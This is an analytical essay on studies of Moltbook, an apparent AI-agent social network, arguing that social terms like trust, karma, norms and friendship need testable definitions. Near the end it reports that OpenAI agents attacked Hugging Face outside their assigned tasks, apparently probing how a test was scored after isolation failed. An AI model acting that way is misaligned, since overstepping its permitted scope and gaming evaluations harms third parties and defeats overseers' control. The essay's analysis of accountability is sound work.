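This is close to the 2.22 on Moltbook, although the program doesn't use the content of the posts or keep a record of who wrote them. The match may be partly luck, since De Marzo and colleagues found that another heavy-tailed curve, the lognormal, fits the largest discussions better. But the program shows that a heavy tail can arise just because attention attracts more attention, so it is not evidence of curiosity, friendship or a wish to belong.

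Moltbook's feed can cause this by itself because it can rank posts by votes, and agents comment on what they see first. Reddit's feed works the same way. De Marzo and colleagues treat the shared design as an advantage because it lets them compare agents with people, but the design may also be the source of the similarity between them. Showing some agents the feed in random order would help determine whether the similarity comes from the feed or from the agents themselves.

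Another similarity is that interest in a post fades as the post ages. Relative to the number of comments a post already had, new ones arrived about 17 times more slowly ten hours after publication than one hour after. This could again be because the feed pushes old posts out of sight.

The researchers also found that a Reddit discussion with ten times as many comments as another has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out four explanations, including hidden downvotes and the author's standing. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the gap between comments and upvotes to the checklist, which long omitted upvoting. However, a general reluctance to upvote would reduce upvotes in small and large discussions alike, so it would not explain why the gap widens as discussions grow.

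De Marzo and colleagues obtained these results after removing 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with comments. These made up 0.8 per cent of all posts but contained about half of the stored comments.

### Rewards, norms and moods

Feng and colleagues compared agents' behaviour with theories from sociology and psychology. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards, enforce norms and pass on conflict, much as people do, but their measurements support a narrower claim in each case.

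To study rewards, Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. The share was about 60 per cent for the agents with the most karma and about 35 per cent for those near the middle of the ranking. They concluded that upvotes encourage agents to post more.

But some of this pattern would arise by chance. If an agent has n posts and its most popular one could equally well be any of them, the average share that comes later is

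(n − 1) / (2n),

which is 33 per cent for three posts and 49 per cent for 50. Agents with little karma tend to have few posts, so their 35 per cent needs no other explanation. The 60 per cent for the most popular agents is above chance. It may reflect the site's history, because posts from the busy launch period could collect more votes than later ones. A better test would give extra upvotes to randomly chosen posts and compare what their authors did next.

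The evidence on norms comes from a wave of automated posts that contained only commands for creating a digital token. Accounts published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in other communities that discussed the wave, and they describe the 305 that were complaints as enforcement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced norms. The two research teams probably disagree mainly about what counts as enforcement. Agents did complain, but nobody has shown that the complaints had any consequences for the token posters or made them stop.

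On hostile posts, 13.7 per cent of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent on other posts. Feng and colleagues call this emotional contagion, but it is a pattern in text. A language model tends to continue in the style of what it has just read, so a hostile post can produce hostile replies whether or not any agent is upset. The pattern could still help a moderator decide which threads to watch.

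### Karma as a trust score

Karma is not a measure of trust, though it is easily mistaken for one. De Marzo and colleagues describe it as something agents gain through their peers' approval, and use it as one measure of an author's standing. Feng and colleagues make the weaker claim that it measures popularity.

Karma may not even measure popularity. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between an agent's karma and how much it posted and commented (0.05) or how many followers it had (0.001). The five accounts with the most karma had 551,000 points in total but had written an average of ten posts each. The researchers conclude that someone allocated this karma from outside, but they do not show who or how. In Feng and colleagues' data, the highest karma for a single agent is 14.6 million, more than three times all the upvotes that Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded on posts and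 comments. Ordinary votes are therefore unlikely to explain every high score.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also say that votes do not reflect quality. Their main evidence is that upvotes hardly depend on a post's length or whether it contains links, but neither is a good measure of quality. A more relevant finding is that the ten accounts that published the most content labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious by an automatic classifier received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. This fits Cairn's field test, in which karma was almost unrelated to a language model's ratings of agents' comments.

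### Three views on borrowed words

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such words in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics", and then assumed that the programs understood things or had goals. He suggested giving the part a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood.

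The same test works for reputation systems. "The assistant hires agents it trusts" sounds sensible, but "the assistant hires agents with a G0034 above 0.8" makes a reader ask what G0034 measures and whether it predicts good translations. If it measures karma, it may not predict them, which is easy to miss when the sentence says "trusts."

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended describing machines by their goals. In a 1971 essay, he used the example of a chess computer. Predicting its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program would take an opponent far too long. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He argued that if this stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour in many situations, nothing more is needed for the system to have beliefs and goals.

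Dennett's argument justifies a human description only when it predicts better than its rivals. If agents on Moltbook posted because they wanted company, they should usually return to read the replies. They rarely did, and the checklist explains this better. A description in terms of goals works well for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because saying that they were trying to find out how the test was scored explains many actions that would otherwise seem unrelated.

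Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone went further in their work on trust from 1998 onwards, arguing that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust. To trust a translator, an agent must want a translation, believe that the translator can and will provide one, and believe that it needs the translator or is better off relying on the translator. They objected to reducing trust to a single probability, because the same number can have different causes.

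Suppose two translators are each right 75 per cent of the time. The first makes mistakes on any day because it lacks skill. The second is right 95 per cent of the time on quiet days and 55 per cent of the time on busy ones, when its operator moves computing power to clients who pay more. With the assistant's usual stakes and no check, hiring the first loses 2.5 per contract on average, while hiring the second gains 7.5 on a quiet day and loses 12.5 on a busy one. A penalty for bad work might also improve the second translator's results, but it would not make the first more skilled.

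This is a good reason to distinguish ability from willingness, but a buyer can do so without deciding whether software has beliefs. The buyer can compare a translator's results on jobs where careless work would save the operator money with its results on jobs where it wouldn't. The operator's willingness is also the one that matters here. Asking the translator whether it intends to do a good job would reveal little, because it can produce a sincere-sounding promise either way.

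McDermott's rule is safer for scores and contracts, where people act on a word without checking what it stands for. Dennett's approach is more useful for investigating an incident, when nobody yet knows which part of a program caused the behaviour. Even then, investigators should state how the program would behave if it had the supposed goal, and look for evidence against that goal.

### Assumptions that lead to bad designs

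Human reputation works partly because people who lose their standing also lose friends and income, and usually can't start again as somebody else. An agent that nobody hires loses nothing itself, though its operator may lose money, so a penalty has to reach the operator or change the software. If an operator runs 1,000 agents that earn equal amounts, a ban on one of them costs it 0.1 per cent of its income, and less if it can register a replacement. On Moltbook, 92.7 per cent of the agents with at least five posts or comments had become inactive by the end of the 40-day study, so a ban at that point would have changed nothing for most of them.

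People also expect a name to stand for a fairly stable character. Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts with their descriptions of themselves and set a threshold that 5 per cent of randomly matched posts and descriptions would pass. Only 5.8 per cent of real posts passed it, so an agent's description barely predicted what it would write. Moltbook could change the routine of thousands of agents overnight by editing one file, without changing their names or records. An auditor should therefore ask who can change an agent's instructions from outside, since a good record offers little protection against a bad instruction from a site the agent obeys.

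A hundred people who recommend a restaurant have usually eaten there separately, but a hundred agents that agree may not have reached their answers independently. They may share a base model, an operator or a checklist, and in an open forum they may have read one another's answers first. A community can also look larger than it is if, for example, ten accounts write half the posts.

Designers who copy human review sites tend to assume that a rating took some effort. A person who bothers to write one has probably had an experience worth describing, but a program can easily produce thousands. A missing rating may also reflect an agent's instructions rather than its opinion. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments on Moltbook received a downvote, but the checklist didn't include judging comments, so the low number isn't evidence that readers were satisfied. The experiments with ALIGN also showed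 that small changes in instructions can greatly alter how agents behave. Market operators should record whether agents were instructed to rate each job before interpreting missing ratings.

### From social terms to tests

Reports about agents can use social words as long as each word is tied to a claim that evidence could show to be false. Banning these words would make the reports hard to read. The table gives such a claim for each of the most common words.

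| Social term | Measurable claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | One agent's estimate that a peer will do a particular task correctly | Collect jobs with an estimate near 0.8 and check whether about 80 per cent succeed |
| Reputation | Pooled records predict an agent's future work | Compare today's scores with results on next month's jobs |
| Gossip | Witness reports lead to better choices of partner | Withhold the reports from randomly chosen buyers and compare losses |
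| Friendship | Two agents deal with each other more than their tasks and the feed would explain | Randomise the feed and see whether they still choose each other |
| Community | Posts in a group share a subject that other groups lack | See whether a program can tell which group a post came from |
| Norm | Agents stop doing something after others object | Compare agents that received objections with similar ones that did not |
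| Punishment | A penalty improves later behaviour | Compare later work by all of the operator's agents, including new ones |
| Character | An agent behaves consistently under the same name | Repeat the same set of jobs every month and after each update |
| Consensus | Agents that agree reached their answers independently | Measure how often they make the same mistakes on jobs with known answers |
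| Deceit | An agent makes false reports more often when they pay | Vary the reward for a false report and compare the reports with the logs |

Moltbook would fail some of these tests. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted its posts into 13 topics and examined the 863 communities with at least ten posts. Only 12 concentrated on a few topics, so most were only labels by the table's definition. The community named after travel, for example, had no posts about travel.

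If a network fails a test, the result applies only to that network at that time. Agents with a longer memory, or with instructions to look after regular partners, might pass the test for friendship. A designer could then predict which partners those agents will choose without having to decide whether they have feelings.

### Blaming the agents

Human terms also influence whom the public holds responsible. The post about agents as slaves looks like a threat if an agent wrote it unprompted, but like a prank if its owner asked for it. To tell which it was, readers would need the agent's instructions, the log of how it produced the text and a list of who had its key, none of which the public had. Exame found 651 comments containing what appeared to be leaked instructions or drafts, including a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment.

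The press still describes agent networks in human social terms. An Associated Press report in Newsday called Moltbook a hub for "AI systems trading gossip", and in November 2026 the summary of Charles and Gherman's *Quand les réseaux sociaux n’ont même plus besoin de nous* still described machines as debating and forming their own communities. Such phrases do little harm in a report about a forum, but they matter more when someone has to be held responsible for damage.

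The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* says that messages from the July attack on Hugging Face showed the agents' "ruthless determination". It adds that they were "unafraid" to give one another orders such as "hold" and "go". Short commands efficiently keep hundreds of programs from interfering with one another, and giving them takes no courage. Calling the agents ruthless also makes the attack sound like the result of bad character, which distracts from things OpenAI could change, such as the impossible tasks in its test and its failed isolation.

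Agents don't only do what people tell them. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so if responsibility required a deliberate order, nobody would be responsible for what happened. A fair description would be that agents run by OpenAI took part in an attack outside their assigned tasks, that OpenAI had set up the test and its safeguards, and that OpenAI answers for both.
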